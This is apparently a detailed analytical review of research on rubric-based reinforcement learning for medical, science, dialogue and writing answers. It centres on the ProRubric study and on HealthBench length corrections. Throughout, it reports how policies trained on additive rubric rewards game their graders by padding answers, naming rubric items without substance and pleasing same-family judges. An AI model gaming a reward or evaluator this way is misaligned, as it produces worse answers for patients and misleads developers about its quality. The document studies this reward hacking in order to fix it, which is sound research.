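| Possible causes | 118 | Lists only harmless causes, or states a definite diagnosis |
| Expected tests | 36 | Omits CT scans of both painful regions |
| Clear communication | 20 | Uses unexplained jargon, or ends without a summary of the safety message |

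Suppose an answer meets every criterion except one in the second dimension, with a weight of 7. Under the additive reward, it scores 226/233, or 0.97. Under ProRubric, it loses all 118 points in that dimension and scores 115/233, or 0.49. The policy can no longer get most of the credit for possible causes by naming only a few.

But the total score is still a sum across dimensions, so an answer that explains the causes, tests and terminology well but never urges the person to get medical help would score 174/233, or 0.75. Each dimension's weight comes from the weights of its items in the original checklist, so the list of possible causes counts twice as much as recognising the emergency.

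The failure clauses also leave many reasons to write long answers. Most of the faults in this example are omissions, which a longer answer avoids. The last dimension even requires the answer to end by summarizing something it has already said.

There is also a weakness in how the grouping was prepared. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's instructions were to resolve contradictions between criteria using an expert-reviewed reference rubric. In all the training data, that reference was the original checklist in a different layout, so this stage added no expert opinion. The automatic checks confirmed that every criterion belonged to exactly one dimension, but not that the descriptions were medically correct.

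The researchers repeated their edits under each reward, and the table gives the change in points. In the "grouped, unchanged wording" column, the criteria keep their original text, but those in a group must all be met together. Whole-rubric scoring is the single overall rating that Gunjal and colleagues used for their best medical model.

| Edit | Additive | Whole-rubric | Grouped, unchanged wording | ProRubric |
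|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item without explaining it | +7.3 | +1.4 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless test | +0.3 | −4.5 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −1.2 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

All three alternatives removed most of the reward for naming items, and ProRubric penalised needless tests most heavily. Deleting the key advice lowered scores only slightly under all three. Even ProRubric deducted only 2.2 points, perhaps because many of the untrained model's answers had already failed the dimension that covered this advice and could lose no more points on it.

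### Results with the same criteria

The next table shows what happened after training. The figures are averages over three seeds, except for the untrained model.

| Reward | Average length (characters) | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 3,000 | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Additive | 11,700 | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Additive, new weights | 12,400 | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Additive, half the token limit | 6,800 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
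| Grouped, unchanged wording | 10,400 | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Whole-rubric | 10,700 | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 9,800 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 11,500 | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| ProRubric with a single dimension | 9,600 | 33.5 | 36.9 |

ProRubric beat the additive reward by 10.8 points on appropriateness and by 2.9 on coverage, so the gain in appropriateness did not come from leaving content out. That gain varied a lot across seeds, from 7.7 to 15.5 points.

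The row with unchanged wording is the cleanest test of the researchers' explanation. The questions and the text of the criteria were the same as in the additive run, but appropriateness still rose by 8.9 points, about a third of the 28.1 points lost in additive training. The researchers conclude that the medical criteria are not to blame, which is too strong, because the other two thirds of the loss remained. Adding up the criteria accounts for part of the problem, and gaps in the rubrics could account for much of the rest.

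The run with new weights is evidence against one simple version of the rubric explanation. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, set the weights of formatting and duplicate items to zero, and gave items that called for needless tests a negative weight. Appropriateness didn't improve, and answers got slightly longer. Ryu and colleagues got similarly disappointing results when they put more weight on absence-based criteria.

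Whole-rubric scoring did as well as ProRubric without grouping or rewriting. With Qwen3-8B it scored 47.6, slightly above ProRubric's 45.8, while the additive reward reached only 29.5. For medical questions, most of the benefit seems to come from no longer rewarding criteria one at a time, and the particular grouping seems to matter less. Letting an answer earn partial credit for a dimension in ProRubric made almost no difference, which also supports this interpretation.

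The version with a single dimension was so strict that nearly every answer failed, because an answer had to meet the whole rubric to pass. About two thirds of the groups of eight answers received identical rewards, which give GRPO no training signal. This is probably why coverage rose less.

All the trained models in the table scored well below the untrained one on appropriateness. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the same model on example answers published with RubricHub, each the best of six by rubric score, appropriateness rose to 66.3. The fine-tuned model matched ProRubric's result on HealthBench as a whole. The rubrics can evidently help to select good answers when there are only a few to choose from. Choosing the best of six leaves far less room to exploit flaws in the score than 300 steps of training against it, though the examples may also have come from a more capable source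 than a 4-billion-parameter model.

### The case that length is not the cause

The researchers conclude that length is "the vehicle, not the cause". They mean that the additive reward gives credit for extra material, so the policy writes long answers to include it, and that shortening the answers without changing the reward would not fix the fault.

The study's main evidence is the additive run with half the token limit, described as length-matched. Its answers were 42% shorter than those of the ordinary additive run, and its appropriateness was 27.1 instead of 26.0, a difference smaller than the variation between seeds. Ordinary additive training had added 8,700 characters to the average answer, and halving the token limit removed 4,900 of them, or 56%. If harm were proportional to added text, appropriateness should have recovered by nearly 16 points instead of 1.1.

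These answers were also 3,000 characters shorter than ProRubric's and still scored 9.7 points lower. Length alone therefore can't explain ProRubric's advantage over the additive reward.

Whole-rubric scoring produced answers only 1,000 characters shorter than those from additive scoring, and it gained 10.7 points. ProRubric with partial credit came within 200 characters of the additive length and gained 10.3 points. At close to 11,000 characters, an answer's content clearly makes a large difference to how well it meets the physicians' criteria.

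In the equal-budget comparison, the researchers had the additive and ProRubric models answer again with a limit of 2,048 tokens and asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro to choose the better answer without a rubric. ProRubric won 83% of the medical pairs that had a clear winner. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the limit is roughly 8,800 characters, which is shorter than either model's usual answer and much shorter than the additive model's. More of the additive answers would have been cut off, and a judge may well mark down an unfinished answer. The researchers acknowledge that the limit also doesn't equalize the length of the answers that weren't cut off.

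### Why length may still matter

Despite its name, the "length-matched" run still produced answers averaging 6,800 characters, 2.3 times as long as the untrained model's. The comparison shows that going from very long answers to long ones doesn't help, but it doesn't test what would happen if additive training produced answers of the original length.

Harm from length could also level off. A reader who has lost the main point in 7,000 characters will not be much worse off with 12,000, and an answer that has already failed the two physician criteria cannot score any lower on them. In that case, cutting a very long answer nearly in half would barely change its score, even if length had caused the whole fall.

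The 4,096-token limit alone doesn't obviously explain why the run's answers shortened to an average of 6,800 characters, since it allows about 17,000, well above the additive model's usual length. The length penalty might explain it. In the main runs, the penalty began 4,096 tokens below the limit. If that setting stayed the same when the researchers halved the limit, the penalty would have started at the first token, and an answer of 11,700 characters would have lost about 0.33 of its reward. Training would then have steadily favored dropping whatever earned the least reward. If so, the run is better evidence for the researchers' view, because the policy kept the wrong material even when training penalized length.

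Runs with a KL penalty kept some answers much closer to the original length. A larger $\beta$ means a stronger penalty.

| Reward and $\beta$ | Average length (characters) | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 3,000 | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Additive, 0.005 | 12,700 | 28.8 | 25.8 |
| Additive, 0.01 | 12,300 | 27.7 | 27.9 |
| Additive, 0.04 | 4,100 | 28.4 | 49.3 |
| ProRubric, 0.005 | 9,100 | 30.2 | 36.9 |
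| ProRubric, 0.01 | 4,900 | 30.5 | 48.0 |
| ProRubric, 0.04 | 3,300 | 28.4 | 53.6 |

With the strongest penalty, the additive model kept most of its appropriateness but gained only 1.8 points of coverage. ProRubric also gained 1.8 points and lost almost no appropriateness. The researchers say the penalty recovers appropriateness only by stopping learning. That is fair for the strongest penalty, since both models stayed close to where they began.

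That judgment is less fair to ProRubric with $\beta = 0.01$, which gained 3.9 points of coverage, almost half of ProRubric's full gain, while its answers grew by only 1,900 characters and it lost 6.1 points of appropriateness. The additive run with half the token limit reached nearly the same coverage, 30.4, but lost 27.0 points of appropriateness. Combining a better reward with a restraint on drift worked much better than shortening the additive model's answers, and is the most promising compromise in the study.

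The additive runs with weaker penalties seem to have done poorly on both length and coverage. With $\beta = 0.01$, answers grew to more than four times their original length but covered only 1.1 points more of the physicians' rubrics. Almost all of the extra text appears to be padding.

Among the additive runs, appropriateness drops steeply between 4,100 and 6,800 characters and hardly changes beyond that, as would be expected if harm from length levels off. But the shortest run also had a strong KL penalty, which limits changes of every kind, so it may have scored better because its content stayed close to the untrained model's. No additive run falls between those two lengths, and the study has no short run whose content was free to change.

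The KL runs also suggest that how the reward combines the criteria matters most when the policy can keep adding text. Without a penalty, ProRubric led the additive reward by 10.8 points. With the strongest penalty, when both models wrote fairly short answers, the lead fell to 4.3 points, just below the 5 points the researchers had set in advance as the minimum they would count as support.

The researchers' phrase fits the comparison between rewards, where the evidence is good, much better than it fits the whole fall from 54.1 to 26.0. As with the Scale AI runs, there are no equally long answers from the untrained model, so the effect of length in that fall can't be separated from the effect of content.

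### Adding a criterion for appropriateness

Another way to repair the reward is to add the missing requirements. The researchers added one fixed criterion to every checklist, which required the answer to address what the person asked, stay in scope and suit that person. It had the same weight as an average ProRubric dimension, between a sixth and a third of the total.

Adding the criterion to the additive reward raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, slightly less than ProRubric achieved by regrouping. Adding it to ProRubric gave 43.1, and adding it to whole-rubric scoring gave 44.1, the highest score of any model trained on a rubric reward without a KL penalty. Coverage, as judged by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did not fall. The researchers leave the criterion out of ProRubric because it requires nearly the same thing as the physician criteria used for the test, so part of the improvement comes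 from training for the test itself.

The researchers also found that the criterion reacts mainly to added text. The training judge marked it unmet for 54.0% of the untrained model's answers. That share rose to 81.7% after the researchers inserted rubric terms, and to 80.5% after they inserted a mildly inappropriate recommendation. Deleting the key sentence raised it only to 57.1%, about the same as paraphrasing did.

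Many of the judge's "unmet" verdicts were also mistaken. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample and found that 52.0% of those on the untrained model's answers were unjustified, as were 67.3% of those on answers with only added detail. The criterion seems to help by acting as a rough penalty for extra material, since the additive reward otherwise has no such penalty.

Yet the answers hardly became shorter. The additive model averaged 10,600 characters with the criterion and 11,700 without it. The policy must have improved the content of its answers more than their length, or else put the useful part where a reader could find it. Ryu and colleagues also tried general criteria, for necessity and correctness, which helped very little. They measured direct preferences between whole answers, so the two results are hard to compare.

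### How far to trust the judges

Every appropriateness figure so far comes from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the size of the loss depends heavily on which model scores the answers. On scores from Doubao-lite, which belongs to the same family as the training judge, appropriateness fell from 78.0 to 69.8 under the additive reward, a loss of 8.2 points instead of 28.1. Coverage rose by 17.7 points instead of 5.5.

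The most likely reason is that the policy had learned to satisfy that family of judges. Before training, Doubao-lite passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed on 27.5% of the positively weighted physician criteria. After additive training, that share was between 44% and 46% for all three seeds. Doubao-lite also tended to favour the longer of two versions. In one run, halving the token limit lowered coverage by 2.8 points when Doubao-lite graded the answers, but by only 0.7 when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. A developer who tested the trained model with a judge from the same family as the training judge would have seen a large gain in coverage and a tolerable loss of appropriateness.

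DeepSeek-V4-Pro might instead score long answers too low, but GPT-5.6-luna, a judge from a third model family, mostly agreed with it. GPT-5.6-luna gave the untrained model 33.7 for appropriateness and the additive model 14.4, again a drop of more than half. It gave ProRubric 20.3, slightly below whole-rubric scoring (21.6) and the grouped criteria with unchanged wording (22.4). ProRubric's lead over the additive reward shrank from 10.8 points to 5.9, and its rewritten descriptions brought no visible benefit over the original wording.

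DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote those descriptions and graded the answers, which might have given ProRubric an advantage. To check, the researchers had Doubao-lite write a new set. For the same seed, appropriateness was 38.1 with the new descriptions and 39.8 with the old ones, so any advantage was small.

The judges disagreed more sharply about whether ProRubric had improved on the untrained model. In the rubric-free comparison, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose ProRubric's answer in about two thirds of the medical pairs with a clear winner, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's in 80.2%. Both judges found that additive training made medical answers worse.

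To see how well DeepSeek-V4-Pro could replace a doctor as a grader, the researchers compared 29,511 of its verdicts with physicians' labels from HealthBench. Its F1 score, averaged over passes and fails, was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician measured against other physicians. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 in HealthBench's own tests.

None of these figures is high, since guessing would give about 0.5 at best. Physicians themselves often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. Random disagreement mostly averages out over thousands of questions, but a consistent bias would not. The judge did worst on the theme labelled complex responses, which concerns whether the level of detail suits the task. It scored 0.45 there, against the physicians' 0.57. That theme has only four of the 34 criteria, but it is the one most closely tied to padding.

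The researchers argue that because the same judge scored every method, its errors limit how closely the appropriateness scores match physicians' opinions but do not affect the ranking of methods. That holds only if the errors are equally common for all kinds of answer. The labelled examples were HealthBench's own responses, and no physician read the trained models' answers, which ran to 10,000 characters or more. Physicians' assessments of a few hundred of those answers, alongside the untrained model's answers, would be better evidence about the 28-point loss than scores from another automated judge.

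## Science, dialogue and writing answers in the ProRubric study

A worried parent needs a short answer, but someone asking for a literature overview or a story may want a long one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained separate Qwen3-4B policies for science, dialogue and writing, with the same additive reward as in medicine. The dialogue and writing prompts came from RubricHub, and the 18,333 science prompts from the data Gunjal and colleagues built for *Rubrics as Rewards*.

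The physicians' criteria apply only to medicine, so the researchers compared the domains on four criteria that suit any question. An answer should address the main request before anything supplementary, adapt to the context the user gave, include only helpful material without repetition, and separate well-supported claims from uncertain ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro checked answers to 200 test prompts per domain against each criterion, and the score is the percentage of criteria met. The researchers fixed this evaluation before training finished, so they could not have chosen the criteria to suit the results.

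| Domain | Untrained model | Change after additive training | Change after ProRubric training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

The changes are averages over three seeds, and under the additive reward each domain moved in the same direction every time.

None of the four criteria rewards completeness, so an answer can add ten relevant facts without gaining a point. The score is good at detecting padding, though, because one needless paragraph can make an answer fail the redundancy criterion. The paper also gives no answer lengths for science or dialogue, so readers can't tell how much those answers grew.

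### Naming items and adding substance

A policy can earn additive reward by naming a rubric item without analysing it, or by adding correct, relevant material that nobody requested. To measure how much reward each earns, the ProRubric study extended its editing test from medicine to the other domains, using 300 training prompts in each. The table shows the changes in reward, on a 100-point scale, and in the percentage of answers that pass the redundancy criterion.

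| Domain | Reward, naming an item | Reward, adding substance | Redundancy passes, naming an item | Redundancy passes, adding substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −17.0 | −25.0 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −26.8 | −31.9 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −29.2 | −33.6 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | −25.6 | −37.5 |

In medicine, naming an item earned about a third as much reward as adding substance. In science, it earned none, and 195 of the 300 edits left the reward unchanged, compared with 37 in medicine. One science criterion requires the answer to derive a threshold energy from a quantity called the four-momentum invariant. Mentioning the invariant doesn't satisfy the criterion, so the policy has to write out the derivation.

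Adding substance raised scores in every domain, even though the researchers describe the added material as something no criterion asked for. The additions must have overlapped with some criteria, or else the judge was lenient. The 22.7-point gain in medicine equals about seven average criteria in a rubric of 30. Science rubrics average only 7.5 criteria, so the 10.8-point gain there is less than the value of one average criterion.

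Adding correct and relevant material also made more answers fail the redundancy criterion than adding bare names did. Whether that material is padding depends on the reader, since a student may welcome a second worked example that a specialist would skip.

ProRubric argues that these two routes account for most of the differences between domains. This explanation fits medicine, where both routes raise the reward and the score fell furthest. But in science, both edits raised the reward less than in any other domain, and the score still had the second-largest fall. In writing, added substance raised the reward slightly more than in dialogue, yet the score improved. The edits show which incentives exist before training, but they don't predict how far a policy will follow them or what its answers will be like.

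### Opposite verdicts on science answers

The researchers also had two judges, working without a rubric, compare the untrained model's answers with the additive model's. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a pair counted as having no clear winner if the judge called a tie or changed its verdict when the order was reversed. The counts combine three seeds.

| Domain and judge | Preferred untrained | No clear winner | Preferred trained |
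|---|---|---|---|
| Science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3 | 35 | 262 |
| Science, GPT-5.6-luna | 151 | 134 | 15 |
| Dialogue, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45 | 117 | 138 |
| Dialogue, GPT-5.6-luna | 81 | 114 | 99 |
| Writing, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 8 | 292 |
| Writing, GPT-5.6-luna | 4 | 30 | 266 |

In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in 262 of 300 pairs. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the trained model in only 15 pairs and the untrained model in about half, and found no clear winner in the other 134. The untrained model won about 90% of the pairs GPT-5.6-luna decided, but this figure overstates how strongly GPT-5.6-luna favored it because it leaves out the undecided pairs.

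A preference for length alone is an unlikely explanation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's much shorter answers in most of the medical pairs it decided. Norman and colleagues found very little verbosity bias in any of their 21 judges, though they warn against assuming the same for other tasks.

Judges seem to agree more about missing content than about surplus content. Soumik tested padded answers and also 25 pairs in which one answer had been cut short. Each of the five judges preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time, but they disagreed about whether padding a complete answer made it better or worse. Such judges are likely to disagree about a science answer that gains both useful facts and surplus text.

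When DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the four criteria separately, it marked as redundant nearly all of the trained model's science answers that it preferred. Those answers passed the redundancy criterion 0–1% of the time, compared with 35–42% for the untrained model's answers to the same questions. Across all the science prompts in this comparison, the pass rate fell by 35 to 36 points for redundancy and by 14 to 18 for fitting the user's context, but rose by 1 for answering the main request first. The four-criterion score fell by 12 to 13 points, about 9 of which came from redundancy.

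The two methods weigh redundancy differently. In a direct comparison, the judge is told to consider, in this order, whether an answer responds to the question, suits the person, is accurate and avoids unnecessary length, so a fuller answer can win despite its length. In the four-criterion score, redundancy always counts for a quarter, and extra facts can't make up for it.

Additive training did make answers more complete, raising rubric coverage from 51.8 to 62.9 on ResearchQA, which supplied the science test prompts. In a weighted average of coverage and the redundancy pass rate, the trained model would lead by about 6 points with 10% of the weight on redundancy and trail by about 12 with half the weight on it. It would lose its lead when redundancy got roughly a quarter of the weight. The exact threshold means little because the two percentages measure different things, but it shows how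 both judges could assess the answers correctly and still disagree.

Other comparisons fall between these extremes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the science model trained with the strong judge won 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons. GPT-5.6-luna's verdicts on ProRubric were also close to even, with 77 pairs for the untrained model, 52 for ProRubric and 171 without a clear winner. DeepSeek-V4-Pro still favoured ProRubric by 253 to 4. The judges seem to disagree less when answers contain less surplus text, but no scientists read the answers to show which judge was closer to their view.

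Longer answers may also make the judges less accurate. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tested four strong judges without rubrics and found that, on three of six datasets, their accuracy generally declined as outputs got longer. The other three showed no general decline, so length alone does not justify dismissing either verdict.

### How much of the science coverage is substance

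*ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to turn survey articles from 75 fields into about 21,000 questions and 160,000 rubric items. Thirty-one annotators with PhD-level expertise assessed a sample and said, in about 70% of cases, that leaving out an item would make an answer worse. When an answer covers more rubric items, the added material therefore probably includes much that experts want, but it can also include a fair amount they would not miss.

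Coverage also rises when the same system writes more. The standard task sets a target of about 250 words to control for length. Without that target, Perplexity's deep research system wrote 1,431 words instead of 267, and its coverage rose from 76.2% to 85.3%. Coverage kept rising up to about 2,000 words. By comparison, experts' answers to similar questions averaged 289 words in earlier work that Yifei and colleagues cite.

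The ProRubric paper doesn't say whether its models received the 250-word instruction. Some of the 11.1-point gain in coverage could therefore come from length alone.

GPQA-Diamond, the multiple-choice science test, gives some evidence of real improvement. Additive training raised the score from 41.1 to 44.7 with Qwen3-4B and from 42.9 to 49.8 with Qwen3-8B. The models ran without a separate reasoning stage, so writing out more steps may have helped them choose the right answer. The smaller model's gain is uncertain, because the test has only 198 questions and one of the three seeds scored 39.4, below the 41.1 the model scored before this training.

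Rubric coverage cannot replace a test of whether a model chooses correct answers, because a model can cover more of a scientific rubric while getting worse at such a test. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's example answers raised its ResearchQA coverage to 63.2, slightly above the additive model's, but lowered its GPQA-Diamond score to 36.0. The larger fine-tuned model gained 11.5 points of coverage and lost 12.0 points on GPQA-Diamond.

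### What ProRubric gives up on ResearchQA

ProRubric covered slightly less of the ResearchQA rubrics than the additive reward did. It scored 61.1 compared with 62.9 for the additive reward on Qwen3-4B, and 64.9 compared with 65.8 on Qwen3-8B. According to the researchers, the ProRubric policy tends to summarise the main methods in a field and sometimes omits niche cases that the additive policy lists.

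Someone who wants a deep research report may be asking for it because of those niche cases. But the loss is uncertain, since the gap with the smaller model was 0.0, 1.3 and 4.1 points for the three seeds. ProRubric's advantage on the four criteria was more consistent, averaging 7.5 points in science and never less than 5.0.

Simpler changes to the reward worked less well in science than in medicine, where scoring the whole rubric at once had matched ProRubric. In science, whole-rubric scoring recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points lost. Grouping the criteria without rewriting them gained 2.6 points, and rewriting them one by one without grouping gained about 2. The researchers conclude that science rubrics need both grouping and rewriting.

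That conclusion needs one more check, because medicine was the only domain where the researchers tested descriptions not written by the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In dialogue, rewriting was unnecessary, since whole-rubric scoring and grouping with the original wording both did about as well as ProRubric.

### Appended and integrated material

The edits that added names or substance put the new text at the end. A trained policy can also put new material before the main point. One medical answer in the paper, for example, doesn't mention calling 911 until after 2,165 characters. If position matters, the same facts might do less harm when the policy works them into the answer than when they are added at the end.

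To test this, the researchers made a version of each edited answer with the added material inside the text instead of after it. They gave both versions the same length budget and compared pairs whose lengths were within 25% of each other. The table shows the increase in reward over the original answer.

| Domain and reward | Pairs | Appended | Integrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, additive | 35 | +41.4 | +40.3 |
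| Medicine, ProRubric | 35 | +48.8 | +52.1 |
| Science, additive | 108 | +19.5 | +18.4 |
| Science, ProRubric | 108 | +28.9 | +28.5 |

Position made little difference to the reward in these two domains. On these pairs, ProRubric also rewarded the added material more than the additive reward did, so it removes most of the reward for bare names but keeps the incentive to add substance. This helps explain why medical answers still grew to more than three times their original length under ProRubric.

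In writing and dialogue, the integrated version scored 4 to 12 points higher, but it was also 14% to 17% longer, so the researchers do not attribute the difference to position. In an earlier version of the test, the integrated material had a much smaller budget than the appended material, and the domains differed by 31 points. That gap disappeared when the budgets were equal.

The researchers conclude that answers lose focus because of the added material and that its position matters little, but the evidence is thin. The paper reports the rewards given, not how each position affected the redundancy criterion. Only 12% to 36% of prompts allowed both versions, and the selected answers were shorter than usual in medicine but longer in the other domains. The additions also increased length by 68% to 105% instead of the planned 50%. With so few pairs, the researchers could easily have missed a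 moderate effect of position.

### Why writing improved

Writing is the only domain where every measure improved. Scores rose from 49.2 to 64.6 on WritingBench and from 27.9 to 35.0 on Creative Writing v3, and both rubric-free judges preferred the trained model in nearly every pair. Yet when the researchers added relevant material to the untrained model's writing, the pass rate for redundancy fell by 37.5 points, more than in any other domain. The trained model must therefore have done something other than add material the way the test did.

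The ProRubric study suggests that policies trained for writing may integrate new material instead of appending it. Its placement test gives this idea little support, since integrated material also had a drawback in every domain. The study leaves the question open.

The writing gain may also be due to a low starting score. The untrained model scored 38.9 on the four criteria in writing, its lowest score in any domain, so there was more to improve. A story also has no urgent advice that extra length could make harder to find, and a reader may want the extra scenes. The paper doesn't break the writing gain down by criterion, so it is unclear whether the text became less repetitive or merely followed the request better.

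Length alone doesn't explain the scores. The fine-tuned model wrote answers 19% to 55% longer than ProRubric's on the two writing benchmarks, but with Qwen3-4B it scored lower on both. But the paper gives no average lengths, and no people judged the writing. Formatting could also have influenced the judges. Most of the judges Soumik tested preferred formatted text far more often than two human annotators did, who chose it 57% of the time on average.

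### Different tasks and different rubrics

Both the tasks and the rubrics differ between domains. Science rubrics average 7.5 criteria in graded tiers, some with negative weights, while the other domains have 27 to 32 positively weighted criteria. The researchers acknowledge that four domains are too few to separate the effect of the task from that of the rubric.

In science, the policy was trained on questions with requirements such as derivations but tested on broad literature questions, so some of its extra text could also come from applying habits learned in training to a different kind of question.

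In the Scale AI study, science answers grew less and lost less quality than medical ones, even though both sets of rubrics came from RubricHub. This suggests that the task matters to some extent, but RubricHub's science rubrics may also differ from its medical ones. A better-controlled experiment would train two policies on the same medical questions, one with short graded rubrics and the other with 30 positive criteria, and compare how long their answers become and how often they fail the redundancy criterion.

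## HealthBench scores corrected for length

In April 2026, OpenAI began deducting points for long answers in the HealthBench results it published with GPT-5.5. Subtracting the points that extra text usually adds shows how much of a gain in score remains.

The length correction comes from HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark of 525 conversations that physicians wrote while trying out a chat assistant for clinicians. About a third of the conversations are deliberate attempts to provoke a bad answer.

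### Points per character

For an answer with a rubric score of $s$, on a scale with a maximum of 1, and a length of $\ell$ characters, the corrected score is

$$s_{\mathrm{len}} = s - c\,(\ell - 2000).$$

An answer of 2,000 characters, or about 330 words, keeps its score, while longer answers lose points and shorter ones gain them. On HealthBench Professional, the adjustment per character, $c$, is 0.0000294, or 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters. Only the final answer counts toward the length, not any reasoning the model writes beforehand. The adjustment applies only to reported results, unlike a penalty in the training reward, which changes how a model learns to write.

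To estimate $c$, OpenAI ran several of its own models at different verbosity settings and measured how the score changed with length, assuming a linear relationship. The rate therefore reflects the average score gain from higher verbosity settings in OpenAI's models. OpenAI accepts that longer answers may be better when they add valuable information, but points out that they also have more chances to meet criteria, can be less useful to patients and clinicians, and offer a way to raise scores without improving the model.

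The rate differs between versions of the benchmark. HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 conversations chosen because leading models did badly on them. HealthBench Consensus uses the 34 criteria by which the ProRubric study measured appropriateness.

| Benchmark | Deduction per 500 characters over 2,000 | Deduction for a 4,000-character answer |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 3.92 | 15.7 |
| HealthBench | 2.99 | 12.0 |
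| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 | 5.9 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.20 | 0.8 |

The rate for Hard is the same as the $c$ of 0.0000784 in later work on the medical model KMed-31B. The model's developers cite an OpenAI update from October 2026 for the figure, but OpenAI had already published it in April.

Longer answers score almost no higher on HealthBench Consensus, probably because OpenAI's models already score about 95 there and few of its criteria apply to any one conversation. On HealthBench Hard, models still miss most of the points, so a longer answer can gain many more.

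In the ProRubric results, additive training halved the score on the Consensus criteria while almost quadrupling answer length. OpenAI's models, by contrast, scored very slightly higher on these criteria at wordier settings, so longer answers can still meet the physicians' most basic requirements. But OpenAI's models are much stronger, and their answers on this version of the benchmark average at most about 4,200 characters, compared with 11,700 after additive training.

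### Corrected scores for OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives raw scores, corrected scores and average lengths for eight models. The table shows six of these models, with lengths in characters.

| Model | HealthBench length | Raw | Corrected | Professional length | Raw | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 | 3,616 | 51.0 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 | 4,863 | 48.0 | 39.6 |
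| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 | 3,400 | 50.0 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 | 3,308 | 51.9 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 | 3,818 | 57.2 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 | 3,228 | 64.1 | 60.5 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest raw score on HealthBench and the lowest corrected one. Its answers were 45% longer than GPT-5's, which at OpenAI's correction rate should have added about 7.9 points, but its raw score was only 1.1 points higher. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.1 wrote longer answers than GPT-5 and scored lower even before the correction.

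From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the corrected score rose on both benchmarks, but the gain is convincing only on HealthBench Professional. Answers there became 15% shorter while the raw score rose by 6.9 points, so the improvement doesn't depend on the value of $c$. On the original HealthBench, the raw score fell by 2.8 points and the corrected score rose by 0.5, a gain that a slightly lower $c$ would turn into a loss.

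OpenAI now recommends HealthBench Professional for comparing leading models. It believes the original benchmark is close to the point where noise hides further progress, and reports that gains on Professional have predicted gains on OpenAI's other tests much better. This may be why GPT-5, the oldest of the eight models, still has the highest corrected score on the original HealthBench.

OpenAI does not mention the deduction in the prompts, so the models can't adjust their answers to suit the formula during the test. Developers know the formula, however, and could train for it. These results also don't isolate the effect of rubric training, because successive models differ in many ways.

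### KMed-31B before and after the correction

KMed-31B comes closer to isolating it because its starting point is public. The South Korean company NAVER built the medical model from Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT in November 2026. For open-ended health questions, the team first fine-tuned a specialist model on example answers from the larger model Kimi-K3. They then trained it with rubrics, using whole-rubric scoring for 200 steps and then additive rewards for 50 steps, with rubrics that a model rewrote during training. Finally, the team trained one model to imitate this specialist and three others that had learned from questions with known answers.

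The next table shows results for models that answer without a separate reasoning stage. The lengths are approximate and are calculated from the size of each deduction.

| Model | Hard length | Raw | Corrected | Professional length | Raw | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 2,600 | 23.0 | 18.5 | 3,300 | 37.9 | 34.2 |
| KMed-31B | 4,100 | 41.9 | 25.3 | 4,400 | 50.2 | 43.1 |
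| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,700 | 38.6 | 41.2 | 3,100 | 62.4 | 59.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,800 | 38.3 | 32.0 | 5,500 | 67.9 | 57.8 |

On HealthBench Hard, KMed-31B's answers exceed the reference length by about 2,120 characters. The length correction deducts 0.784 points per 100 excess characters, which lowers the model's score by 16.6 points. On HealthBench Professional, its answers exceed the reference length by about 2,415 characters, but the deduction is only 7.1 points because the rate per character is lower.

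NAVER's main claim is that KMed-31B has the highest raw score on Hard of all the models compared, including the commercial ones. The model leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 3.3 points on raw score but trails it by 16.0 after the correction. The correction also reverses the order of the two commercial models on Professional, where Claude Opus 5 has the higher raw score and GPT-5.6 Sol the higher corrected score.

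The comparison with Gemma is more informative about training. On Hard, answers became about 1.6 times as long, and correcting for length reduces the gain from 18.9 points to 6.8. On Professional, they became about a third longer, and the correction reduces the gain from 12.3 points to 8.9. Length could account for nearly two thirds of the improvement on Hard and about a quarter on Professional. Some of the growth in length may come from imitating Kimi-K3's answers rather than from rubric rewards, but NAVER doesn't report lengths for each stage, so the two effects can't be separated.

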